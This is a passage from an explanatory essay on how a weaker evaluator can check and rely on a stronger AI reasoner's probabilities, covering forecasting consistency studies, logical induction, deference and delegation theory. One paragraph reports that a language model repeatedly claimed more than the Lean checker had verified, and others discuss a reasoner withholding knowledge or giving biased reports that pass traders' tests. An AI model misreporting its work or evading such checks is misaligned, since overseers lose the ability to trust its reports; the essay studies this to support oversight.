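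Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured such contradictions by the profit a trader can make from them. In their market, a trader who moves the price of a sentence from f to p gains log p − log f if the sentence is true, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − f) if it is false. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.50 and its negation 0.60. The trader moves these prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and gains about 0.01 whether or not A is true. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as a failure if it allows a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01.

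The logarithms make the measure stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 0.89 for A and 0.01 for its negation add up to 0.90, while forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 add up to 1.10, so both pairs miss 1 by 0.10. But the first pair allows a guaranteed profit of about 0.057, more than five times as much as the second.

Paleka and colleagues wrote ten checks of this kind and applied them to eight language models from 2024, with and without instructions to reason step by step. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that they generated from news articles. All the questions had answers by the time of the study, but concerned events after the models' training data ended. On the examples based on the forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check in 58 per cent of cases. It failed the check that a claim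 is no more probable than its consequences in 27 per cent.

The models that contradicted themselves more also tended to be less accurate. Over all ten checks, the correlation between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score was 0.62 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on those from news articles. The correlation varied widely from check to check. The table gives it for six of the checks and shows whether a forecaster who answers 0.50 to every question would pass each one.

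| Check | Correlation with error, forecasting sites | Correlation with error, news | Passes with 0.50 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| A is no more probable than its consequences | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| "A or B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
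| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |

A forecaster that always says 0.50 passes seven of the ten checks, including all four that are not in the table. It fails the last two checks in the table, which were the best guides to accuracy overall. But a forecaster could pass all ten, and be perfectly consistent, without knowing anything about the world. For example, it could treat every basic question as an independent toss of a fair coin, giving 0.25 to "A and B" and 0.75 to "A or B".

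The correlations are between models, and Paleka and colleagues warn that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. They tested few models and left out those that did worse than random guessing. They also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini by making it consistent. They used a program to ask it related questions and replace its answers with the nearest prices that left no guaranteed profit. This made the model more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

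*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports more success with a method that compares the model's reasoning behind conflicting forecasts before correcting them. If a model thinks a candidate is more likely to win by at least 5 per cent of the vote than by at least 1 per cent, at least one forecast is wrong, but the numbers alone don't show which. The method improved both consistency and accuracy.

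Later studies differ on how consistent language models have become. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models correctly handled sets of questions where only one answer could be true or one event included another, and described this ability as largely mature. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) looked for the largest guaranteed profit across whole sets of stock market forecasts. It found that inconsistency was common, often sizeable, and worse when the questions had richer logical relations, even for models that did well on simpler ones. Both findings could hold if models have learned the simplest rules but fail to apply them consistently when many apply at once. *Dutch Books for Language Models* also found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

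### From settled questions to unsettled ones

Under the criterion, an evaluator can't infer from a reasoner's good record on settled questions that its other prices are good too. In the coin example, the two reasoners give the same price every day to every sentence that doesn't mention tosses 2 and 5. Their records on settled questions are identical, but they disagree forever about whether the first seven tosses were heads.

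The inference is much safer if the questions to be settled are chosen at random. Suppose an evaluator asks for prices on 1,000 questions, then picks 200 of them at random and pays experts to settle them. If 20 of the prices are badly wrong, the chance that the audit misses all 20 is about 1 per cent. The reasoner can't be careful only with the audited questions, because it doesn't know which ones will be picked. But this works only for questions that someone could be paid to settle. A reasoner can often recognise a question that nobody will ever settle, and may answer it by a different method or with a different aim.

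There is some evidence that training language models on settled questions can make their forecasts more consistent on unsettled ones. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 checks from questions that resolve in 2028. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used these long-term questions to test a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after it was trained to forecast by reinforcement learning. The training reduced the arbitrage measure by 15 per cent overall, and by 67 per cent on the check about consequences, but raised it by 46 per cent on the negation check. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes in its review of this research that training on forecasting outcomes can reduce arbitrage even though it doesn't target consistency directly. These results don't show that the forecasts for 2028 are accurate, which nobody can check yet.

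Logical and causal links to settled questions also give only limited help. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh observe that "Bob committed the crime" may never settle, but is connected to claims that can, such as "someone will find evidence against Bob". Suppose a reasoner thinks Bob is guilty with probability 0.50, and that someone will find evidence with probability 0.80 if he is guilty and 0.10 if he is not. Its price for finding evidence must then be 0.45. A second reasoner gives guilt a probability of 0.25, and evidence a probability of 0.90 if Bob is guilty and 0.30 if he is not, so its price is also 0.45. If the reasoners price many such cases in the same way, and people find evidence in 45 per cent of them, both are perfectly calibrated on the question that settles. To tell which is right about guilt, the evaluator needs some cases in which guilt itself is settled, for instance by a confession,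 and a reason to think that those cases resemble the rest.

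## Can the evaluator base decisions on the reasoner's probabilities?

When making a decision, an evaluator must accept a stronger reasoner's probabilities, correct them or ignore them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that if you cannot predict which way a reasoner errs, you should adopt its estimate.

### Adopting an estimate you can't improve

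In *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky calls a reasoner epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict a directional bias in its estimates. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you should not expect it to overestimate the number by 10 per cent. If you had reason to expect that error, it could use the same reasoning to correct its estimate. Yudkowsky compares such a reasoner to the stock market. Where trading is heavy, he accepts "the market's beliefs as though they were my own", as quoted in Quotables' *What capitalism is good at* (2018).

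Inexploitability gives some support for basing decisions on the reasoner's probabilities. If the evaluator can program a trader to predict the reasoner's errors, that trader will eventually profit from any lasting bias on questions that are answered promptly. But a price can be predictably wrong without anyone profiting. Yudkowsky's example is a town where house prices are too high. Nobody can sell a house they don't own, so people who expect prices to fall cannot bet on it. The evaluator's traders can sell as well as buy, but slow answers limit them similarly.

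The argument for adopting the estimate also assumes that the reasoner reports what it believes. One commenter on Arbital's entry argues that superintelligences are efficient at everything because they correct any bias they know about and predict their own errors better than humans can, so no human can predict a bias that remains. But a superintelligence that corrects known biases in its beliefs may still give biased reports, since a reasoner can withhold knowledge and still pass the traders' test.

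Suppose a reasoner knows which sentences in a set are true but gives each a probability of 0.50, and the evaluator has no idea which are true. The evaluator loses nothing by adopting 0.50, which was already its own estimate, but it would be wrong to conclude that nobody can do better. Suppose each sentence comes with a bet that wins 1 if the sentence is true and loses 1 if it is false. At a probability of 0.50, the bet is worth nothing on average. Someone who knew which sentences were true would accept only the winning bets and gain an average of 0.50 per sentence, so an investigator who could find out for 0.20 each would be worth hiring. An evaluator that thought nobody could do better than 0.50 would turn the investigator away.

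### When to let an expert decide

Philosophers have studied the more general problem of what it takes to defer to an expert before you know what the expert thinks. A principle called Reflection tells you to adopt the expert's opinions, whatever you learn them to be. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) point out that this fails for a modest expert, who isn't certain that her own opinions are the ones to defer to. If you suppose that she is the expert, you must be certain that she is, but adopting her opinions would make you uncertain.

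They propose that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather let her probabilities settle it than your own. You keep your own goals, and only the probabilities are hers. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. Let X be any quantity that depends on how the world turns out, such as the payoff of a bet, and let E(X) be the expert's expectation of it, meaning the average of its possible values weighted by her probabilities. You totally trust her if, for every X and every number t,

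your expectation of X, given that E(X) ≥ t, is at least t.

It follows that if her expectation is at most t, yours should be at most t as well.

The equivalence is easiest to see with two options, A and B. Let X be the payoff of A minus the payoff of B. The expert chooses A if her expectation of X is positive. Total trust with t = 0 then implies that you also expect A to do at least as well as B. If she chooses B, the same argument applies with A and B swapped. So you never expect to lose by letting her choose. The proof for larger sets of options takes more work.

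If total trust fails, there is some decision you would rather make yourself than leave to the expert. Suppose you think that houses she values at 100 or more are worth only 90 on average, and that she never gives a value between 95 and 100. If she chooses for you between a house and 95 in cash, she takes the house whenever she values it at 100 or more, and each time you expect to be 5 worse off than with the cash.

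Checking probabilities one proposition at a time can miss such a failure. Dorst and colleagues describe three possible worlds, to which you give probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. Your opinions satisfy the trust condition for every proposition, even conditional on other propositions. But you expect to lose 0.26 on a bet that the expert would accept whichever of her possible opinions she holds. The bet pays 29 in the first world and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third.

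### An overconfident adviser

Total trust doesn't require you to agree with the expert. Levinstein illustrates this with a weather forecaster, Alice, who always gives a 100, 75, 25 or 0 per cent chance of rain. You think rain is 40 per cent likely before hearing from her, and 70 per cent likely if she says 75. This made-up record of 100 days fits his description.

| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain |
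|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 8 |
| 75% | 40 | 28 |
| 25% | 20 | 4 |
| 0% | 32 | 0 |

Alice is overconfident when she says 75 per cent, but it rains on exactly 75 per cent of the days when she says 75 or more (36 of 48). Suppose a ticket costs 0.72 and pays 1 if it rains. You would never buy one on your own. Alice would buy one on each of those 48 days, paying 34.56 in total and collecting 36, so you gain 1.44 by letting her decide. With this record, delegating would do at least as well as deciding yourself at any ticket price.

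You would do even better by combining her forecasts with what you know about her. When she says 75 per cent, a ticket is worth only 0.70 to you. If you buy only when she says 100 per cent, you pay 5.76 and collect 8, a gain of 2.24.

This works because the decisions concern only rain. If you could also bet on "it rains and Alice says 75 per cent", your disagreement about those days would matter, and total trust would fail. Dorst and colleagues note that for an expert who is certain of her own standing, trust on every question amounts to Reflection. Trust on a limited set of questions is weaker and closer to the trust people place in a doctor or weather forecaster.

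### Which failures of trust can a trader profit from?

A trader would profit from Alice by selling a share at 0.75 on each of the 40 days when she gives that forecast, because it would receive 30 and pay out 28. The traders therefore hold her to a stricter standard than you need for decisions about rain.

Traders can enforce total trust when its failures show up repeatedly in answers that arrive promptly. Suppose a reasoner prices sentences in groups of ten, and in groups whose prices add up to at least 7, only six sentences are true on average. A trader who sells one share of each sentence in those groups gains at least 1 per group on average. It doesn't have to know which sentences are false, because it can use the prices to decide when to sell. Its orders must change continuously with the prices, so it has to increase them gradually near the threshold.

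The traders can't detect a failure that depends on knowledge they lack. If the evaluator employs an engineer who can tell likely claims from unlikely ones, but no trader uses her judgement, the evaluator may make better decisions with her opinion than with the prices. This is a reason to record her forecasts and let traders use them.

Trust may also fail on a question that is never settled. Dorst and colleagues show that, whenever trust fails, a bookmaker can still make a guaranteed profit by dealing with both parties. The bookmaker offers you one bet before you adopt the expert's opinions and another afterwards, and you lose money on the two combined in every case. But the evaluator's traders deal only with the reasoner, so they can't make this profit.

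### Decision rules as traders

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considers people who buy forecasts from a provider that doesn't know how they will use the forecasts. For example, a hospital may use a model that predicts skin diseases from images, and its losses from treating or not treating a patient may differ from those of other hospitals.

Decision calibration applies to a set of loss functions, each giving the loss from every action under every outcome, and a set of decision rules, each turning a prediction into an action. Predictions are decision calibrated if, for every loss function and rule in these sets, the average loss calculated from the predictions equals the average loss that actually occurs. A hospital can then calculate its average losses in advance, which helps when it can't follow up on every patient.

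The evaluator also can't do better by switching from the rule that minimises predicted loss to another rule in the set. The minimising rule's predicted loss is no higher than the other rule's, and predicted and actual losses are equal for both, so its actual loss is no higher either.

Full calibration needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of classes being predicted. Zhao and colleagues show that decision calibration needs far less if people choose among a limited number of actions, and they give a method for correcting an existing model to achieve it. In their tests on skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, this method led to better decisions than earlier recalibration methods. The guarantee holds on average, so an individual patient's prediction may still be badly wrong, and it applies only to decision rules based on the prediction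 alone.

That second limit matters when the evaluator has its own information. Suppose a reasoner gives each of 1,000 machines a 30 per cent chance of having a fault, and 300 are faulty. Inspecting a machine costs 2, and an undetected fault costs 10. At that probability, leaving a machine uninspected costs 3 on average, so the evaluator inspects them all for 2,000. But half of the machines are old, and 50 per cent of those are faulty, compared with 10 per cent of the new ones. An evaluator that inspected only the old machines would spend 1,000 on inspections and lose 500 to faults in the new ones, saving 500 overall.

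A trader can profit from the same information. For each machine, let p be the price, y the outcome, and D(y) the amount the evaluator saves by following its own rule instead of the price. Since y is either 0 or 1, we can write

D(y) = D(p) + k(y − p),

where k is D(1) − D(0), and D(p) is the saving that the price predicts. The action chosen from the price has the lowest predicted loss, so D(p) is never above zero. A trader who buys k shares, or sells them if k is negative, earns k(y − p), which is therefore at least D(y). For a new machine, k is −10. The trader sells ten shares at 0.30 and gains 2 on average, while the evaluator's rule saves 1.

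So if the evaluator has a rule that keeps beating the prices by some average amount, it has a profitable trader, provided that answers arrive promptly and the stakes are limited. If that trader belongs to the class, the reasoner must eventually change its prices until the rule no longer saves money on average. In this example, prices of 0.50 for old machines and 0.10 for new ones would be enough. The guarantee is therefore useful to a decision-maker if the trader class contains the rules they would otherwise have used, including rules that use information other than the price. An evaluator can list those rules in advance and run each one as a trader.

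### Actions that nobody tries

The argument about machines assumes that the outcomes eventually become known whatever the evaluator decides. But the decision often determines which outcomes become known. Suppose a reasoner gives a bridge a 90 per cent chance of failing if lorries use it, and the evaluator bans lorries. Nobody then learns whether the reasoner was right. The same problem arises with conditional prices. If the reasoner prices "lorries cross" at 0.010 and "lorries cross and the bridge fails" at 0.009, the conditional probability of failure is 0.90. If lorries never cross, both shares are worthless, and a trader who thinks the true chance is 0.10 cannot make money from that belief.

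Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, mention a problem of this kind as a reason one can't build a theory of choice simply by maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities. An agent could occasionally choose at random so that every action gets tried, but they do not think rationality should require this. They replace those probabilities with a standard for the agent's choices.

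In their theory, an agent faces a series of decisions. It makes each choice, estimates the reward it will get, and then sees only the reward for the option it chose. It also considers a class of hypotheses, for example all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not above its actual rewards on average.
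- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall between the rewards and the promises must grow without limit.

Suppose that on each occasion the agent can take either a certain payment x or a lottery that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly x. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent's estimate can be below x only finitely often. Another hypothesis recommends the lottery and promises slightly less than 0.50. If the agent can't predict the digits, the lottery pays more than this on average when the agent tests the hypothesis. The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of x and 0.50. Since the agent isn't allowed to overestimate, it must earn that much on average, and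 it can do so only by taking the lottery when x is below 0.50 and the payment when x is above.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The winner chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small regular allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so one that has lost all its money eventually gets another try.

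If a hypothesis in the class can identify options that each yield at least some known amount of reward, the agent's average reward in the long run is provably at least the average of those amounts. An evaluator could therefore include its own rules in the class, let a stronger agent of this kind decide, and expect to do at least as well as any rule whose options reliably yield at least the reward it predicts.

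The agent needs more computing power than the hypotheses in its class. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in time, it could always recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never follow the recommendation, so it would never get the evidence needed to reject the hypothesis. A reasoner with more computing power than the evaluator can meet the standard for every rule the evaluator can run, though the evaluator itself can't.

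To meet the guarantee in the bridge example, the agent must eventually let some lorries cross if a hypothesis keeps predicting high revenue from them, and the bridge may collapse. The theory also considers only the reward for the current decision, not its effects on later ones. It suits decisions that the evaluator makes often and where mistakes do little harm.

### Trusting another reasoner as one's later self

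Logical induction has a theorem about a reasoner's trust in its own future beliefs. It applies to any sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write down, where the reasoner prices the nth sentence on day n and again on a later day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved, roughly, that for large enough n, a logical inductor's day-n price for the sentence, conditional on its later price being above p, is at least about p. This has the same form as the trust condition for propositions. The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, because a sentence may refer to its own later price.

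A trader enforces this by trading with the reasoner on both days. Suppose that today "the later price will be above 0.80" costs 0.50, and "the sentence is true and the later price will be above 0.80" costs 0.30. The reasoner's probability for the sentence, conditional on the later price being above 0.80, is therefore only 0.60. The trader buys one share of the second statement and sells 0.8 shares of the first, for a net 0.10 in cash. If the later price is not above 0.80, both statements' shares are worthless. If it is, the trader owes 0.80 on the shares it sold, but it can sell its share of the second statement back to the reasoner for about the sentence's new price, which is more than 0.80. Either way, it keeps at least about 0.10 without waiting to learn whether the sentence is true.

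This doesn't work if the later price belongs to another reasoner. Suppose the evaluator is a logical inductor, and the second statement becomes "the sentence is true and the stronger reasoner prices it above 0.80". When the stronger reasoner announces a price of 0.90, the evaluator doesn't have to buy the share for close to 0.90. The trader could sell a share of the sentence to the stronger reasoner, but the criterion for each market counts only the gains made in that market. To profit from the evaluator alone, the trader has to wait for the answer.

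The evaluator can still learn to trust the reasoner from its record. If at least 80 per cent of the sentences that the reasoner prices above 0.80 turn out to be true, and the answers arrive promptly, traders will profit from the evaluator until it gives weight to those prices. Traders have no such record for questions that are never settled. In the earlier example with unrecorded coin tosses, two logical inductors disagree forever. One can compute the other's prices without changing its own, so it doesn't trust the other, even though no trader can exploit either.

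In 2026, Abram Demski and Anson Berns worked on a fuller theory of trust between logical inductors. They used one inductor to model human scientific and philosophical progress and another to model an improving AI system, then asked when the first can justifiably trust the second. Demski started by translating the results of Dorst and colleagues into the language of logical induction. He then looked mainly for arrangements that would deserve trust, while Berns focused on ones that would not.

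Readers have reason to be cautious about the claimed results. The researchers did most of the work with the language model Claude Opus 4.8, which they asked to check everything in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. When Demski released the chats and summaries, he said he had not read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. He had found large gaps several times between the model's claims and what Lean had verified, and he expected there were more. He planned to write a version he had checked himself.

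Demski also listed limits that would remain even if the proofs were sound. The model uses a simple decision theory that does badly when others predict one's choices, and it does not account for self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if a forecast that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money, forecasts of 0.95 and 0.05 may both be accurate. Traders would have no reason to bet against either, but a decision-maker would much prefer the forecast of 0.05. The model also covers only whether the AI system's training rewards the right thing, not whether it produces a system that pursues that thing.

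### When the expert wants something else

So far the evaluator has used the reasoner's probabilities to pursue its own goals. If it lets the reasoner choose the action, the reasoner's goals matter too. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study when someone should delegate to an agent that may know more but have different goals.

In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and receive nothing. She always opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob can look in another box, which lets him rule out one amount that isn't in hers. If he shared her goals and decided for her, she would gain about 2.33 on average. But in half of the cases Bob gets an extra 4 if the box is opened, and in the other half he loses an extra 3. He therefore opens some boxes that Alice would leave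 closed if she had his information, and leaves closed some that she would open. Her average gain falls to about 1.92, so she does better by deciding for herself, even though Bob knows more.

Alice could avoid the problem by asking Bob for his probabilities and making the decision herself, which would get her the full 2.33 if he answered honestly. But his goals may also affect his answers, and traders can correct only the distortions they can detect.

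Herrmann and colleagues prove that delegating every possible decision to an agent requires almost complete agreement with it. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and goals, and that the range of possible actions is rich enough. Under these assumptions, you should be willing to delegate everything only if, after learning what the agent believes and wants, you would agree with it whenever you strictly prefer one action to another. Accuracy can't make up for different goals, because some decision will always depend on the difference.

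The evaluator can base a limited set of decisions on the reasoner's probabilities. Herrmann and colleagues compare the average result of delegating with that of deciding oneself, across the decisions likely to arise. They also consider reach, their term for the opportunities an agent may have that its principal lacks. In one example, Alice can choose whether to open each of three boxes, while Bob can choose from the same three and two better ones. Although they have the same beliefs and goals, Alice earns an average of about 0.67 per box and Bob earns 1.90. Alice would gain by delegating even if Bob kept 1 per box for himself. Reach can also make delegation worse, since an agent with more options may have more harmful ones.

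They suggest that a principal could learn whether to delegate by trying both options and comparing the rewards. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning method settled on the better choice. They add that this is less helpful when the stakes are high, because the principal may not be able to risk the trials.

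## What is gained by giving the traders more computing power or the reasoner's program?

An evaluator can strengthen the guarantee by running more capable traders. Adding traders of the same ability has little downside, since going from 1,000 traders to a million raises the number of straight wins needed at a price of 0.50 only from 15 to 25. The evaluator can also give each trader more computing time or a longer memory, or let it read the reasoner's program. These changes can expose errors that weaker traders miss, but they have a limit, because a trader that can run the whole reasoner can beat it on questions about the reasoner's own prices, however good the reasoner is.

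### Waiting instead of adding power

In logical induction, a trader's time limit grows with the day number, so the same class of traders can do more work each day. In the earlier example, deciding the nth sentence takes n³ steps, so the thousandth takes a billion. A trader limited to n² steps on day n has a million steps on day 1,000 and a billion by day 31,623. If the answer hasn't arrived by then and the reasoner still prices the sentence at 0.50, the trader can work out the answer and bet on it.

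Garrabrant applies this idea to exponential-time traders in *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*. Such a trader may take up to c × 2^(n^c) steps to produce its nth order, where c is a constant. If a reasoner is a logical inductor, then by Garrabrant's theorem the prices it publishes on days 2^(2^n) (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on) form a logical inductor against these traders.

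To prove this, suppose some exponential-time trader exploits the prices on those days. A copy can trade in the full market by placing the original trader's nth order on day 2^(2^n) and doing nothing on other days. Computing the nth order takes at most c × 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c. Since 2^n eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, this is eventually no more than c times the day number, so the copy runs in polynomial time. The copy holds the same shares as the original. Between its trading days, its holdings don't change, and the settlement process can only rule out worlds. Its possible losses are therefore bounded and its possible gains unlimited, like the original's. The copy is then a polynomial-time trader that exploits a logical inductor, which is impossible.

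The same argument works for other time limits. If prices are safe from traders that take n² steps, then the prices on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on are safe from traders that take n⁴ steps, because n⁴ is the square of n².

The converse fails. A reasoner could set its prices carefully on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, and publish arbitrary numbers on all other days. Exponential-time traders could be unable to exploit the careful prices even if the full sequence never converged.

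With unlimited time, an evaluator can wait instead of using a wider class of traders, but this doesn't help an evaluator with a fixed computing budget. If it can give each trader a billion steps a day, a trader that needs n² steps on day n fits within the limit until day 31,623. From then on, the evaluator has to cut the trader off early, so the trader stops becoming more capable.

The days in the theorem also soon become impractically far apart. The fifth is day 4,294,967,296, nearly 12 million years after the start. The settlement process keeps running between these days, and the theorem covers only the sentences still unsettled when each day arrives. If the answer to the thousandth sentence arrives on day 10,000, a trader that works it out on day 31,623 is too late to profit.

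### Short and long memories

An evaluator that can't wait has to use stronger traders from the start. Research on financial markets suggests that these traders might profit where weaker ones can't. Economists call a market efficient if its prices fully reflect all available information, so that nobody can profit by studying past prices. *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) argues that efficiency makes sense only relative to the resources traders have. A hedge fund with powerful computers may profit from a market that looks efficient to a day trader.

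Hasanhodzic and colleagues model traders that differ in memory. A memory-m trader sees the last m returns (daily price changes) and may bet on whether the next return will be positive or negative. It gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. For every m, they construct a market in which no memory-m trader gains on average but some memory-(m + 1) trader does.

For traders who remember only the last two returns, the market produces returns in groups of four, each either 1 or −1. Coin tosses determine the first three, and the fourth is their product. These traders can't predict the fourth return because the first, which they have forgotten, is equally likely to make it 1 or −1. A trader with a memory of three multiplies the last three returns and bets on the result. It is right about the fourth return in every group and breaks even on average on the rest. If a reasoner priced "the next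 return will be positive" at 0.50 every day, this trader could profit, but traders with a memory of two could not.

Weak traders can also create opportunities for stronger ones. In the model, a correct forecast moves the return by 1 towards zero and a wrong one moves it by 1 away, so repeated mistakes can make some returns very large. In one example, a random pattern of 20 returns turned into a bubble after 16 rounds of trading by the best memory-3 strategy.

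Hasanhodzic and colleagues prove that a strong trader can sometimes earn more after a weak one has traded. Their example is a repeating pattern with two halves. Each half contains a return of size 30, whose direction a trader with a long memory can predict, and ends with a return of size 1. The small returns also follow a rule, but it is reversed from one half to the other. The trader can't predict them because nothing it remembers at that point shows which half it is in. It gains 2 per repetition, from the two large returns.

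A trader with a short memory can predict only the large return in the first half. If it trades first, that return shrinks to 29 while the large return in the second half stays at 30. The long-memory trader can use this difference to tell the halves apart, so it can predict both small returns as well and gain 4. If another long-memory trader had traded first, both large returns would have shrunk to 29 and its gain would have stayed at 2.

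A reasoner that adjusts its prices to satisfy an evaluator's weak traders might leave similar traces for stronger traders to use. This doesn't follow from the model, because its traders act one after another and it leaves out the price-setter. The logical induction algorithm balances all the traders in its class at once, so none of them can make unlimited profit from the traces that others leave. But this guarantee doesn't cover stronger traders outside the class.

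No realistic increase in computing power is likely to let traders find every pattern in past prices. *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010) links market efficiency to the difficulty of finding the best strategy as traders' memories grow. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) argues that predicting whether a market will reach a given state is, in general, as hard as any PSPACE problem. If so, traders would miss some patterns because finding them takes too much computation.

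### Four levels of access

The evaluator can also let its traders see more of the reasoner. In their work on outcome indistinguishability, Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives patients' files with outcomes that either really happened or were drawn at random using the program's probabilities. The program passes if the board can't tell which. How hard it is to pass depends on what else the board may see.

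| Level | What the board sees | Equivalent condition | Size of a program that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Each patient's file and outcome | Multiaccuracy | s/ε² |
| Sample access | Also the prediction for each of these patients | Multicalibration | s/ε² |
| Oracle access | Also the prediction for any other patient it asks about | None given | s × q^(1/ε²) |
| Code access | Also the program itself | None given | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

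Here, s is the size in logic gates of the largest test the board can run, and ε is the largest difference the test may detect. The maximum number of queries the board may make is q, and d is the length of a patient's file in bits. The sizes leave out constants, including those in the exponents. At the code-access level, the tests may also grow with the length of the program, since they have to read it.

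A board can check only averages within the groups it can recognise unless it sees the predictions, which let it check calibration within those groups too. Dwork and colleagues prove that passing the board's tests is equivalent to passing these checks on groups, and that efficient tests correspond to groups that are easy to recognise.

Oracle access lets the board ask how a prediction would change if the patient were slightly different. Similarly, a trader could reword a question and see whether the price changes. Suppose a reasoner prices 1,000 questions at 0.60, and 600 are true. When the trader rewords them, half of the prices stay at 0.60 and half fall to 0.20. If 80 per cent of the questions with steady prices are true and 40 per cent of the others are, the trader can buy the steady ones and sell the others at the original price of 0.60, gaining an average of 0.20 per share. A trader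 that saw only the original prices would break even.

Passing takes the program much more computation at the two highest levels. Halving ε makes the bound for sample access four times as large, but it raises the factor q^(1/ε²) in the bound for oracle access to its fourth power. Dwork and colleagues also show that no method can do much better at oracle access if counting the groups of k mutually linked points in a network is as hard as researchers believe.

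A test with oracle access is harder to pass, so passing it is stronger evidence about the program. Dwork and colleagues conclude that if courts use programs to predict risk, auditors should be able to query these programs and not just read their past predictions. This suits a weak evaluator, because the reasoner does most of the extra work and the evaluator only has to ask more questions.

### Traders that can run the reasoner

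The traders in logical induction have something close to oracle access, because they can use the price of any sentence on any day up to the current one. The class of traders includes every polynomial-time program, so some of them have the reasoner's program built in, but they don't have time to run it before they have to trade.

The traders' lack of time protects the reasoner on sentences about its own prices, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 0.50". Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, if there is one such sentence for each day, a logical inductor's price for the day's sentence approaches 0.50, or 0.80 if that is the threshold. They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking you about the claim "your confidence in this claim will be below 80 per cent at 10 o'clock tomorrow". If you become sure of the claim, your confidence is too high for it to be true.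 Your confidence ends up so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

A trader that can run the reasoner's program before placing its order knows the day's price exactly. It buys a share if the price is below 0.50 and sells one otherwise. The reasoner loses at least 0.50 whatever price it chooses.

The rule that orders must change continuously with prices doesn't prevent this. The trader has already worked out the price, so it can place a fixed order to buy or sell one share, whatever price is published. If answers arrive within a day, the trader can bet every day with only one share at risk. If they take longer, it can wait for each answer before betting again. Its possible loss is bounded and its gains grow without limit, so it exploits the reasoner.

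Any reasoner that is a computer program, however powerful, can be exploited by some trader able to run it in time, so no guarantee can cover all such traders. For the same reason, no logical inductor runs in polynomial time. If one did, a polynomial-time trader could run it and exploit it.

An evaluator might be able to run a reasoner that it could never have built. If the evaluator wins bets about the reasoner's current prices by running a copy, that is no evidence that the reasoner's other prices are bad, so the test should leave out questions about current prices. On ordinary questions, calculating today's price early gives a trader little advantage, because the reasoner is about to publish it.

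A trader with a copy of the reasoner's program can gain more by running it for longer than the reasoner has. Suppose the reasoner prices a theorem at 0.60 today but would price it at 0.90 after ten times as much computation. A trader that does the extra computation can buy at 0.60 and sell when the price rises. Its profit shows that the reasoner had more to discover, but not that the reasoner used its time poorly.

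### Systems that people assume are accurate

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a related limit, that no AI system that may decline to answer can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. They call a system accurate if it is never wrong when it answers, and trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate. A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

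Panigrahy and Sharan's proof is easiest to follow for a system A that judges whether programs always stop. Suppose a program G runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G always stops, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops immediately. An accurate A can't answer that G always stops, because G would then run forever. G therefore always stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this in a few lines, but A can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to systems that use randomness or may not finish, and to tasks such as planning.

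As with the sentence about its own price, the right answer about G depends on the system's output. But A can stay accurate by giving no answer, whereas a reasoner must publish a price, and a trader that can calculate that price will profit from it.

The observer also needs much more computing power to beat the reasoner than to answer the question about G. Someone who assumes that A is accurate can work out, without running A, that G stops, even if they are far weaker than A. An observer who assumes that a reasoner is inexploitable can conclude only that the price will be close to 0.50. They have to calculate the price to find out which side of 0.50 it is on.

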